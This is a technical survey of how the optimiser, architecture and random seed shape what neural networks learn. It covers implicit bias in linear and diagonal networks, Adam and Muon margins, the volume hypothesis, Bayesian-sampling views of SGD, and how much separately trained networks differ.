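Linear networks isolate the effect of architecture, because every design below can express the same linear functions. In a fully connected linear network of any depth, gradient descent converges to the same boundary as in a single-layer model, the one with the maximum Euclidean margin. The proof assumes that the loss reaches zero. Other designs lead to different boundaries.

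In a diagonal linear network with L layers, the effective weight on input i is a product of L separate weights, one per layer. The cheapest way to build a product of size |βᵢ| is to give every factor the size |βᵢ|^(1/L), and the sum of their squares is then L|βᵢ|^(2/L). Minimising the squared norm of all the weights therefore means minimising

Σᵢ |βᵢ|^(2/L)

For two layers this is the ℓ₁ norm. Deeper networks favour solutions with few nonzero entries even more strongly.

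Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, found that the same penalty applies in linear convolutional networks, but to frequencies instead of input coordinates. A convolution slides one set of weights along the input, and a Fourier transform turns this into a separate multiplication at each frequency. A convolutional network with L layers is therefore a diagonal network in the frequency domain, and gradient descent favours classifiers that use few frequencies. The result assumes that the filters are as wide as the input and that the loss tends to zero, and it guarantees only a stationary point of the penalised problem.

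With two inputs there are two frequencies, the sum of the coordinates and their difference. For the training input (1, 2), these are 3 and −1 (up to a common factor), so the solution whose frequency coefficients have the smallest ℓ1 norm uses only the sum. Its weight vector points along (1, 1) and puts (2, −1.5) in the positive class. Gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network can therefore favour the same boundary as sign descent on the plain linear model. On a two-layer diagonal network, gradient descent favours the direction (0, 1), as coordinate descent does on the plain linear model.

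These limits do not depend on the size of the starting weights, but the outcome of a finite run can. Vardi describes a study of diagonal networks in which training stopped at a fixed small loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the starting weights were large for that level of accuracy, the classifier came close to maximising the Euclidean margin, as in the kernel regime. The asymptotic penalty would have determined the classifier only after much longer training.

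### Adam and Muon on networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the KKT result to optimisers with momentum. Adam converges to a stationary point of the margin problem in which the norm is the largest absolute weight. For Muon, the norm is the largest singular value in any layer.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The network's output must vary smoothly with the weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ReLU units. The steps are infinitesimal and use the full gradient, and the learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1). The theorems treat Adam as having no stability constant and Muon as computing its update exactly. They also assume that the direction of the weights converges, and that the limiting direction has a positive margin.

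In experiments with two-layer networks that classified 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd, each kind of optimiser achieved the largest margin in its own norm. This also held for ordinary ReLU units, which the proof does not cover.

The condition on the learning rate turns out to be essential for Adam. In November 2026 Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, analysed learning rates proportional to t^α and found three regimes:

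| Range of α | With three layers | Margin that Adam favours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | Below −0.67 | Max-norm, for smooth networks |
| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | −0.67 to −0.17 | Max-norm, if the gradient's direction converges and no entry vanishes |
| Above 1/L − 1/2 | Above −0.17 | A weighted Euclidean margin that differs from run to run |

A constant learning rate (α = 0) falls in the last row for any network with more than two layers.

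This happens because Adam divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of past squared gradients. This average can shrink by at most a factor of β₂ per step, where β₂ is the setting that controls how slowly past gradients lose weight. If the gradients fall faster than √v, the steps become smaller and the fall slows down. Above the lowest range of α, the loss therefore eventually shrinks by a factor of about √β₂ per step, whatever the schedule. With the usual β₂ = 0.999, that is about a factor of ten every 4,600 steps.

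When α is above 1/L − 1/2, the late gradients are too small to change the relative sizes of the entries of v, which large early gradients have already fixed. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed preconditioner, which depends on the initialisation because the early gradients do. For deep linear networks with one unit per layer, Gronich and Vardi prove that no non-constant function R(θ) describes Adam's choice for every data set and every initialisation. For wider linear networks, they rule out every convex R, including all squared norms. On some data sets with two examples, the limiting direction varies continuously with the initial weights.

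These theorems also assume infinitesimal steps, full batches, ε = 0, a loss that tends to zero and a margin that stays positive. To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 digits. The max-norm margin was largest for the fastest-decaying schedule and smallest for the nearly constant ones. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and ordinary starting weights, this ordering persisted until training stopped, at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps.

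### Muon as people run it

Computing Muon's update exactly takes a lot of computation, so implementations approximate it. They divide the gradient matrix G by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of its entries) plus a constant ε of about 10⁻⁷, then apply a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that the approximation changes the limit for linear classifiers with matrix inputs. Exact Muon maximises the spectral margin, which measures the size of a weight matrix by its largest singular value, whereas the approximate version maximises the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does.

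The argument resembles the one for Adam. Once G is much smaller than ε, the input to the polynomial is approximately G/ε, whose singular values are close to zero. There the standard polynomial multiplies its input by about 3.4445, so five applications multiply it by about 485, and the update is roughly 485G/ε. The remaining deviations from gradient descent have a finite sum, so the two paths stay within a bounded distance of each other. Since both paths grow without bound, their directions must agree in the limit.

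For the single training input diag(2, 1) with label 1, the Frobenius solution is proportional to diag(2, 1) and the spectral solution to the identity matrix. Removing ε while keeping the number of polynomial steps fixed does not always restore the spectral solution. For example, one step of a simpler cubic polynomial gives diagonal entries in the ratio 1.57 to 1. With the cubic polynomial and a fixed ε, Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by letting the number of steps grow logarithmically during training. For the standard polynomial, their guarantee also requires ε to vary with the gradient.

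Their theorem for the approximate version assumes separable data and a constant learning rate. With logistic loss, the default ε and inputs of norm 1, that rate must be below about 10⁻⁹, far smaller than the rates used in practice. The theorem also covers only the end of training, when gradients are far below ε, so it does not rule out a long earlier phase in which practical Muon favours the spectral margin, as Adam favours the max-norm margin while gradients are still large compared with ε.

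### Which boundary predicts better

In October 2026, Kim, Song and Yun proved in *From Geometry to Generalization* that these differences can affect accuracy on new data. They studied linear classifiers on data where each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud around a random mean and the number of classes grows in proportion to the input dimension. They compared exact Muon and full-batch Adam without ε to row normalisation, which scales each class's gradient to the same length.

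With enough examples per class and a high enough dimension, row normalisation almost certainly gives the highest accuracy. It turns each class's weight vector towards the mean of that class. Adam turns each weight vector towards the vector of signs of the mean's entries, which is about 37° from the mean on average. Muon distorts the directions by equalising the singular values of the matrix of class means.

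Which method does better depends on the data. Adam can outperform row normalisation if the class means and the noise both vary much more along some input coordinates than along others, and in nearly the same pattern. Applying the same random rotation to the means and the noise removes Adam's advantage, because Adam scales each coordinate separately and the pattern no longer lines up with the coordinates.

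## Whether the optimiser or the architecture does the selecting

The solutions described so far depended on the starting weights, the optimiser and the loss. But if most weight settings that fit the data make similar predictions, almost any way of finding one will work, and the architecture is responsible for the good predictions. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, because it concerns how much of the space of possible weights the good and bad fits occupy. The opposing view is that good fits are rare, and that training reaches them because of its noise, step size and path.

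### How noise moves the weights between minima

Plain gradient descent stops once it reaches an exact fit, but random errors in the labels keep it moving. Suppose we train the network with one ReLU unit and output a · max{0, wᵀx} on the input (1, 2) with label 5, and at every step we add a new random number with mean zero to the label.

- The noisy label makes the error nonzero, so the gradient step pushes the weights off the set of exact fits.
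- Later steps pull the weights back, because the label is still 5 on average.
- The weights do not return to the same point. Let p be the length of the part of w that lies along the input, and let s be the noisy label minus the current output. A step adds √5·ηsp to a and √5·ηsa to p, which multiplies a² − p² by 1 − 5η²s².

For small steps this factor is below 1 whatever the sign of s, so the effects of updates in opposite directions do not cancel. The weights move along the set of exact fits until a and p both equal about 1.50. The loss is also flattest there, because the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue, 5(a² + p²), is smallest when a = p. With a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, the difference between a² and p² halves about every 1,200 steps.

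The move can change the function. From a = 1 and w = (3.4, 0.8), the prediction on (1, 0) rises from 3.4 to about 4.6, because a grows while the part of w orthogonal to the training input stays the same. From a = 1 and w = (1, 2), the prediction stays at 1. The noise moves the weights to a flatter minimum in both cases, but it does not favour either prediction.

Training with label noise and small steps generally moves the weights towards a smaller trace of the Hessian (the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues). In the model with squared weights, β = u² − v², this favours particular predictions. The trace at an exact fit is at least 4Σᵢ |βᵢ|xᵢ², which is 40 for β = (0, 2.5) and 20 for β = (5, 0). Label noise therefore leads to (5, 0) from any positive starting weights, if training runs long enough. Without noise, very small starting weights lead to (0, 2.5).

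Mini-batches cause a different kind of noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, write each mini-batch gradient as the full gradient plus a random error whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. When the network fits the data exactly under squared error, every example's gradient is zero, so this noise disappears. It can influence which exact fit training reaches, but it can't move the weights afterwards. The noise persists if weight decay or random data augmentation prevents an exact fit.

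### Step size and flatness

Large steps have a similar effect even without noise. In the network with one ReLU unit, the factor 1 − 5η²s² also applies when s is the ordinary error. With small steps, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps but quarters the effect of each, so the total effect halves.

A more general formula comes from work by Barrett, Dherin and others that Geiping and colleagues describe. To second order in the learning rate, gradient descent follows the path that very small steps would take on the loss

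L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

With mini-batches, the average of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖² over the batches B replaces ‖∇L(θ)‖² in the penalty. If two batches have gradients of 3 and −3 for some weight, the full gradient for that weight is zero and adds no penalty, but the average of the squares is 9. Training with mini-batches therefore penalises weight values at which the gradients differ between batches.

Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum where an eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/η, so large steps rule out sharp minima. In full-batch training, the largest eigenvalue often grows until it reaches this limit. The loss then spikes and recovers, and training continues with the eigenvalue close to the limit.

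It is less clear whether flatness explains good predictions. Laurent Dinh and co-authors pointed out in 2017 that rescaling a ReLU network changes its sharpness but not its function. For the network with one ReLU unit, setting a = 0.01 and enlarging w to compensate raises the largest eigenvalue to about 250,000. Rescaling each network to be as flat as possible before comparing them would remove this ambiguity, but every exact fit in this example would then have the same largest eigenvalue, about 22.4, whatever it predicts on (1, 0).

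Experiments also show a loose connection between the largest Hessian eigenvalue and how well a network predicts. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) confirmed that large learning rates improve predictions in mini-batch training, but found a discrepancy between mini-batch and full-batch training that the eigenvalue could not explain. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network, improved predictions without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

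### Training without mini-batch noise

Geiping and colleagues tested whether image networks need mini-batch noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed each gradient from all 50,000 training images. With the usual settings, full-batch training did far worse than mini-batch training, so they changed the settings one after another.

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
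| Mini-batches of 128 images | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the length of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty is the one that mini-batches add implicitly, computed over fixed blocks of images. Adding it to mini-batch training made no significant difference. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient did not close the gap, giving 61.41% or 79.25% depending on the type of noise.

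These runs still used random data augmentation. When Geiping and colleagues replaced it with ten fixed altered copies of each image, full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for mini-batch training on the same copies. With no augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, which was higher than mini-batch training with default settings (84.32%) but lower than mini-batch training with retuned settings (90.07%).

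Randomness is therefore unnecessary for good predictions on this task. But accuracy depended heavily on the step size, the limit on the gradient and a penalty designed to imitate mini-batches, so the experiment does not show that the optimiser is unimportant. Part of the original gap came from poor optimisation, since the unmodified full-batch runs fitted the training images badly.

### Two recent theories of the training path

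Even without noise or large steps, the result can depend on when training stops. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyse full-batch training with infinitesimal steps. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels depend on one direction in the input space, plus noise. If the output weights start small, a network with m hidden units goes through three stages:

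- At first, for a length of time that does not depend on m, the network learns the relevant direction. Training error and test error fall together.
- Then the training error falls slowly, while the gap between the two errors stays small.
- After a time of order m, the network starts to fit the noise. The training error goes to zero, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

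By the end of training, when the network fits the data exactly, it therefore predicts worse than it did earlier in the same run. Wider networks start to overfit later, even though they have more weights. The preference for simple functions appears only if the starting weights are small enough. Montanari and Urbani derive most of this picture with a method from statistical physics that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. They report that it matches real networks well and prove two results that support it.

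In a second theory, noise eventually erases the influence of the starting weights. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, study two-layer networks trained with weight decay and with Gaussian noise added to every weight at each step. As the width grows and the steps shrink, the distribution of the units' weights converges to a single limit, for any starting distribution without heavy tails. At noise level 1/β, its density at weights θ is proportional to

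e^(−βΨ(θ))

where Ψ(θ) measures how much a unit with weights θ would add to the penalised loss, given all the other units.

When the noise level then goes to zero, the units' input weights and biases line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two labelled groups. Ten points in general position in a plane allow 92 such divisions, so even an infinitely wide network ends up with at most 183 directions. Each direction has a different pattern of positive, zero and negative values on the training inputs.

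In this setting, the trained function depends on the strength of weight decay but not on the seed. Weight decay changes the loss and usually prevents an exact fit. The theorem requires the width to become infinite before the training time does, so it gives no guarantee for a particular network after a particular number of steps. The proof replaces the ReLU with a smooth, bounded approximation.

### Guessing the weights

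The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to remove the optimiser. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network classified all the training examples correctly. They used LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 weights, on two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They also showed that the same network could fit its training examples perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test examples. Even so, the networks found by random guessing predicted much better than linear models.

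The method works only for tiny training sets, because a random labelling matches 16 binary labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in about four billion. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training examples. For larger sets, they searched near the best weights found so far, without using gradients, and again got accuracy similar to gradient descent's. They acknowledged that these searches do not directly test the volume hypothesis, because a local search is also an optimiser.

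The earlier paper *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained a VGG13 network with thirteen methods, eleven of them gradient-based. Every method produced a network that predicted far better than a linear model. This suggests that the choice of method is not decisive, although a linear model is a weak baseline and results differed between methods.

Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights of each layer to a standard size, then compared guessed and trained networks only when their losses were similar. Guessed networks mostly had higher losses, so without this restriction stochastic gradient descent did much better. Supporters of the volume hypothesis can say that networks with similar losses predict equally well however they were found, but a critic can reply that the optimiser's contribution is to reach a low loss.

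Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem with the comparison, which is that its result depends on the size of the starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks by gradient descent and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guessing did about as well as before.

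The scale at which the weights are drawn does not affect guessing, because multiplying a layer of this ReLU network by a positive number does not change the predicted classes. It does affect gradient descent, because large weights produce large scores. The cross-entropy loss is then already tiny once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, so training almost stops while the margin is still small. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data, with weights drawn at the standard size, and this further training improved test accuracy in almost every case.

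They then varied the size of the networks, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. For each setting, they collected 100 networks per method that fit the training data, and repeated this with four training subsets.

| Change | Gradient descent | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| More width | Accuracy improves | Accuracy stays about the same |
| More depth | Accuracy stays the same or falls | Accuracy falls |

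Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser, since guessing does not improve with width. Depth does harm under both methods, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. These results concern very small training sets, and deeper networks often do better with more data. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing also improves with width, but Peleg and Hein attribute this finding to how the earlier study rescaled the loss. Among networks with similar losses, the trend with width reverses when the margin is measured by how quickly the output changes with the input.

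Both sides can also cite experiments in which training reaches bad fits as well as good ones. Liu and colleagues made gradient descent reach bad minima by first training on random labels, so gradient descent does not always find a good fit. But they chose those starting weights to produce a bad fit, and such weights may occupy a negligible share of the weight space.

Guessing can now work for much larger models if it starts from weights that gradient descent has already found. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that adds random noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained language model. The method keeps the versions that score best on a task, combines them by majority vote, distils them into one model, and repeats. It reached 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and did better than standard reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of computation. Good solutions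 must therefore be fairly common near the pretrained weights, but we cannot infer from this how common they are among all possible weights.

### Training as approximate Bayesian sampling

Sampling random weights until a network fits the training data is a form of Bayesian inference. The distribution of the weights defines a prior over functions, and discarding every function that disagrees with the data gives the posterior. If gradient descent produces each function about as often as random sampling would, one could predict its results from the architecture, the distribution of the starting weights and the data.

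In linear regression with normally distributed starting weights, the two distributions are identical for plain gradient descent. In the running example, drawing the weights with standard deviation σ and keeping only those that fit the label gives predictions on (1, 0) with mean 1 and variance 0.8σ², just as training does. Training with the preconditioner diag(4, 1) instead gives a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25σ², so the two distributions no longer match.

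Two 2017 papers looked for a similar connection in training noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* treats training with a constant learning rate as a process that moves to an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the resulting distribution of weights approximates a Bayesian posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the match would be exact only if the noise stayed constant and were equally strong in all directions, but mini-batch noise meets neither condition.

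Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions found by training with functions drawn from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 training images and a million random starts, and drew a million functions from the approximate posterior. They defined a function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions.

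The average test error was 1.88% for stochastic gradient descent and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results of both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The functions that both methods found made up 97.70% of the gradient descent runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on images of clothing and for a network that classified film reviews. They conclude that the architecture explains most of the tendency towards good predictions, while the optimiser makes smaller adjustments.

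The agreement is less remarkable than it seems given the number of possible functions. Both methods classify nearly all the test images correctly, so the probable functions differ only on a few difficult images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so about 100 error rates, one per image, nearly determine the distribution. The Bayesian samples also came from the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks, since guessing weights that fit 10,000 images is impossible. The experiment therefore supports the hypothesis for wide networks on fairly easy tasks, where small differences in accuracy are hard to see.

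### When most exact fits predict well

Recent theory shows that the volume hypothesis holds in some cases and fails in others. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in matrix factorisation, guessing's predictions for the missing entries become no better than chance as the width grows, and nearly perfect as the depth grows.

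The effect of width follows from the central limit theorem. Each entry of a product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many small terms, so the entries are almost independent, and a random guess that matches the observed entries is almost no help in predicting the missing ones. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find low-rank matrices even when the factors are wide. Multiplying many random matrices has the opposite effect from widening them. Each factor stretches some directions more than others, until one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one.

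Depth therefore helps guessing here, although it hurt in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, so the architecture's bias is useful only if it suits the task.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a positive result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They choose a network of width W and depth D uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples within a small tolerance, with every weight between −M and M. They assume that some much smaller network, of width w and depth d, approximates the true function closely. The argument compares two volumes:

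- A large network can contain a slightly perturbed copy of the small one and switch off the remaining units with negative biases. Weights leaving those units can then take any value, because the units output zero. Only about wWD weights need to stay within narrow ranges, out of roughly W²D in total.
- A network that is wrong on a fraction t of all inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn). More data therefore remove bad networks exponentially fast.

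The good networks outweigh the bad ones once tn is large compared with wWD, ignoring logarithmic factors and the depth of the small network, so the error rate of a random exact fit is at most of order wdWD/n. For W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, wWD is about 100,000, while the network has about 10 million weights. The omitted factors can be large enough to offset much of this difference, so the theorem does not give realistic error rates for networks of ordinary size.

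Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. Their proof adds narrow spikes to the small network so that the network fits the wrong labels without changing most other predictions. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is of order Wε. For a width W of 1,000, the bound is informative only if far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Because the bound rises with width, it cannot explain why gradient descent often benefits from wider networks.

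### What this means for dependence on the data

If the training dynamics select the solution, the predictions depend on the optimiser, the learning rate, the noise and the stopping time as well as the data. They need not depend on the seed, however. In the theory of Liang and colleagues, the noise removes all influence of the starting weights.

If the architecture selects the solution, changing the optimiser should have little effect. The data alone still do not determine the predictions, because another architecture or distribution of weights gives a different prior. But when Madhow and Wang's theorem guarantees a low error rate t, two randomly chosen exact fits differ by more than twice the tolerance on at most a fraction 2t of inputs. The data then nearly determine the predictions, although the weights can be very different.

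With two classes, two networks can disagree only on inputs that one of them gets wrong. The average accuracies in Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 images therefore limit the average disagreement to about 34% of test images for two guessed networks, and about 7% for two networks trained by gradient descent from standard starting weights. On that task, the data and the architecture leave much of the outcome open, and the optimiser narrows the range of outcomes considerably.

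## How far separately trained networks differ

To measure how much the training data constrain the final network, researchers train the same architecture repeatedly and change only the random seed or the optimiser. How much the resulting networks differ depends on what the researchers compare. Two networks can have the same average loss but give different answers to individual examples, behave differently on unfamiliar inputs or have different internal representations.

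### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind it trained on. The models need not fit the training data exactly. D'Amour and colleagues wanted to explain why models that test well often fail in use, and they found that identically trained models often have different faults. A common explanation for such failures, that the training data contain misleading clues such as ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious skin lesions, does not account for these differences. If a model has to use such clues to score well, every training run should have the same fault.

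Researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted copies of them, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
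| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's ImageNet accuracy did not predict its accuracy on corrupted images. On ObjectNet the networks' accuracies were almost equal, but two networks gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Part of that increase comes from the lower accuracy on ObjectNet, since networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers. Larger networks that had first trained on 300 million other images disagreed less often, on 6% of ImageNet images and 25% of ObjectNet images.

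Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in their random initialisation before fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were fewer images from the new camera, but this does not fully explain the extra variation.

### Average performance

Much of the variation between runs may be harmless. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their higher scores were mostly luck.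 Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points with an unlimited supply of similar test images.

This happens because a network's errors on different images are almost independent across seeds, as Mingard and colleagues also found. For example, 36.2% of the runs correctly classified one difficult image and 60.7% correctly classified another. If these events were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

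For two classes, Jordan derives the size of the variation between runs from calibration, which here means that of the images a fraction q of runs label positive, a fraction q are positive. If the runs are calibrated, a randomly chosen run is wrong on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance of its error between runs is half that, q(1 − q). If errors are also independent across images, the variance of the error rate on n test images is the average error rate divided by 2n. With 10,000 images and an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points.

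If a fraction q of runs assign an input to one of two classes and the rest assign it to the other, two runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). Under calibration, this is also the error rate, so two networks that are each wrong on 5% of inputs disagree on about 5% of inputs. Changing the seed therefore changes which images the network gets right, with little effect on its overall accuracy.

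Jordan found exceptions that fit the results of D'Amour and colleagues. Among networks trained separately on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. In paraphrase recognition, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the language model BERT-Base and 2.08 for the larger BERT-Large.

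Average losses are similarly stable in language-model pre-training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), and ran each of three conditions five times.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initialisation and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initialisation only | 0.0076 |
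| Data order only | 0.0072 |

Their fitted curve puts the loss of a model this size at about 3.60, so the variation is roughly 0.2%. Five runs are too few to rank the two sources, but each source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together, whereas independent effects would give a combined standard deviation of about 0.0105. This is probably because training amplifies any small difference. Earlier work, which Jordan reproduced, found that changing a single bit of the starting weights can cause as much disagreement as changing the whole seed, depending on how long the networks are trained.

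The variation matters more when researchers compare methods by small differences in score. They commonly rank image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real images. A lower FID is better. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained one model with 25 seeds and generated ten sets of images from each trained network. The average FID was 34.7. The standard deviation across the retrained networks was 0.44, and many papers claim improvements smaller than this. Generating new images with the same network gave a standard deviation of 0.14.

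Such generators learn to remove random noise from images, and training draws new noise at every step. Varying only this noise gave a standard deviation of 0.34 in FID, compared with 0.29 for the initialisation and 0.22 for the data order. When Dufour and colleagues fixed all three, rounding differences between parallel processors still moved the final weights apart by 5–6% of their norm, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.05.

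The variation persisted with larger models and longer training. The standard deviation stayed at about 1–2% of the average FID for all four model sizes, and a lucky seed could reach a given score with as little as half the computation an unlucky one needed.

### Predictions on single examples

The runs of Kim and colleagues had almost equal losses but made clearly different predictions. An ensemble shows how different they were. For each context, it averages the logarithms of the probabilities that K models give to each possible next token, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one:

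p_ens(s) = (1/Z) exp((1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(s))

Here s is a token and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all tokens. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members plus log Z. Since a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, Z is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all the models give the same probabilities. The ensemble's loss is therefore lower than the average loss of its members by −log Z, which measures how much the models disagree.

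Suppose one model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Whichever word comes next, their average loss is about 1.20, while the ensemble gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss of an ensemble of their 300-million-weight models would approach 3.34 as more models were added. That is about 0.26 below the loss of one model, a gap more than 30 times the standard deviation of the loss between seeds. It is also lower than the 3.43 they estimate for a single, infinitely large model trained on the same data. Varying only the initialisation or only the data order between models gave most of the benefit of ensembling.

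Multiple-choice tests show the same contrast. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Accuracy was mostly stable, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both 410-million-weight models whose loss had suddenly spiked during training. But agreement on individual answers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If answers are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions.

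Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, when the models had learned little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a related pattern in five seeds of each of these models. It compares their next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities.

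- Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probabilities to every token.
- From step 16 to 256, they learned how common each token is, and their predictions became much more alike.
- From step 256 to about 2,000, they began to use the context, each in a different way, and their predictions moved apart.
- After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ones did not.

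Every model's loss fell throughout training, so models can become more accurate while becoming less alike. By the end, the models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but they agreed less on rare tokens than they had before training.

### Changing the optimiser

Changing the optimiser can alter predictions more than changing the seed. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) forecast the next day's volatility (how much a price moves) for shares in the S&P 500. They combined four architectures with three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times and tested on 564,795 observations. Only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations had significantly different average errors.

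The optimisers then started from the same weights and used the same data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons within an architecture, switching optimisers changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating a run with the same optimiser; the exception was transformers trained with Adam and Muon. The predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

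Such a gap is easy to produce when the labels are noisy. Suppose one model is as accurate as possible and a second model's predictions differ from the first's by 10% of the first's typical error. The second model's typical error is √(1 + 0.1²) times the first's, or about 0.5% larger. Average error is then a poor test of whether two models are interchangeable. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to build portfolios, the amount of trading differed by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before costs.

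However, the learning rate and weight decay were tuned separately for each optimiser, so the experiment compares complete training set-ups, not just update rules. A simple linear model also had a lower average error than any of the networks, so the results may not carry over to tasks where networks do much better than simpler methods.

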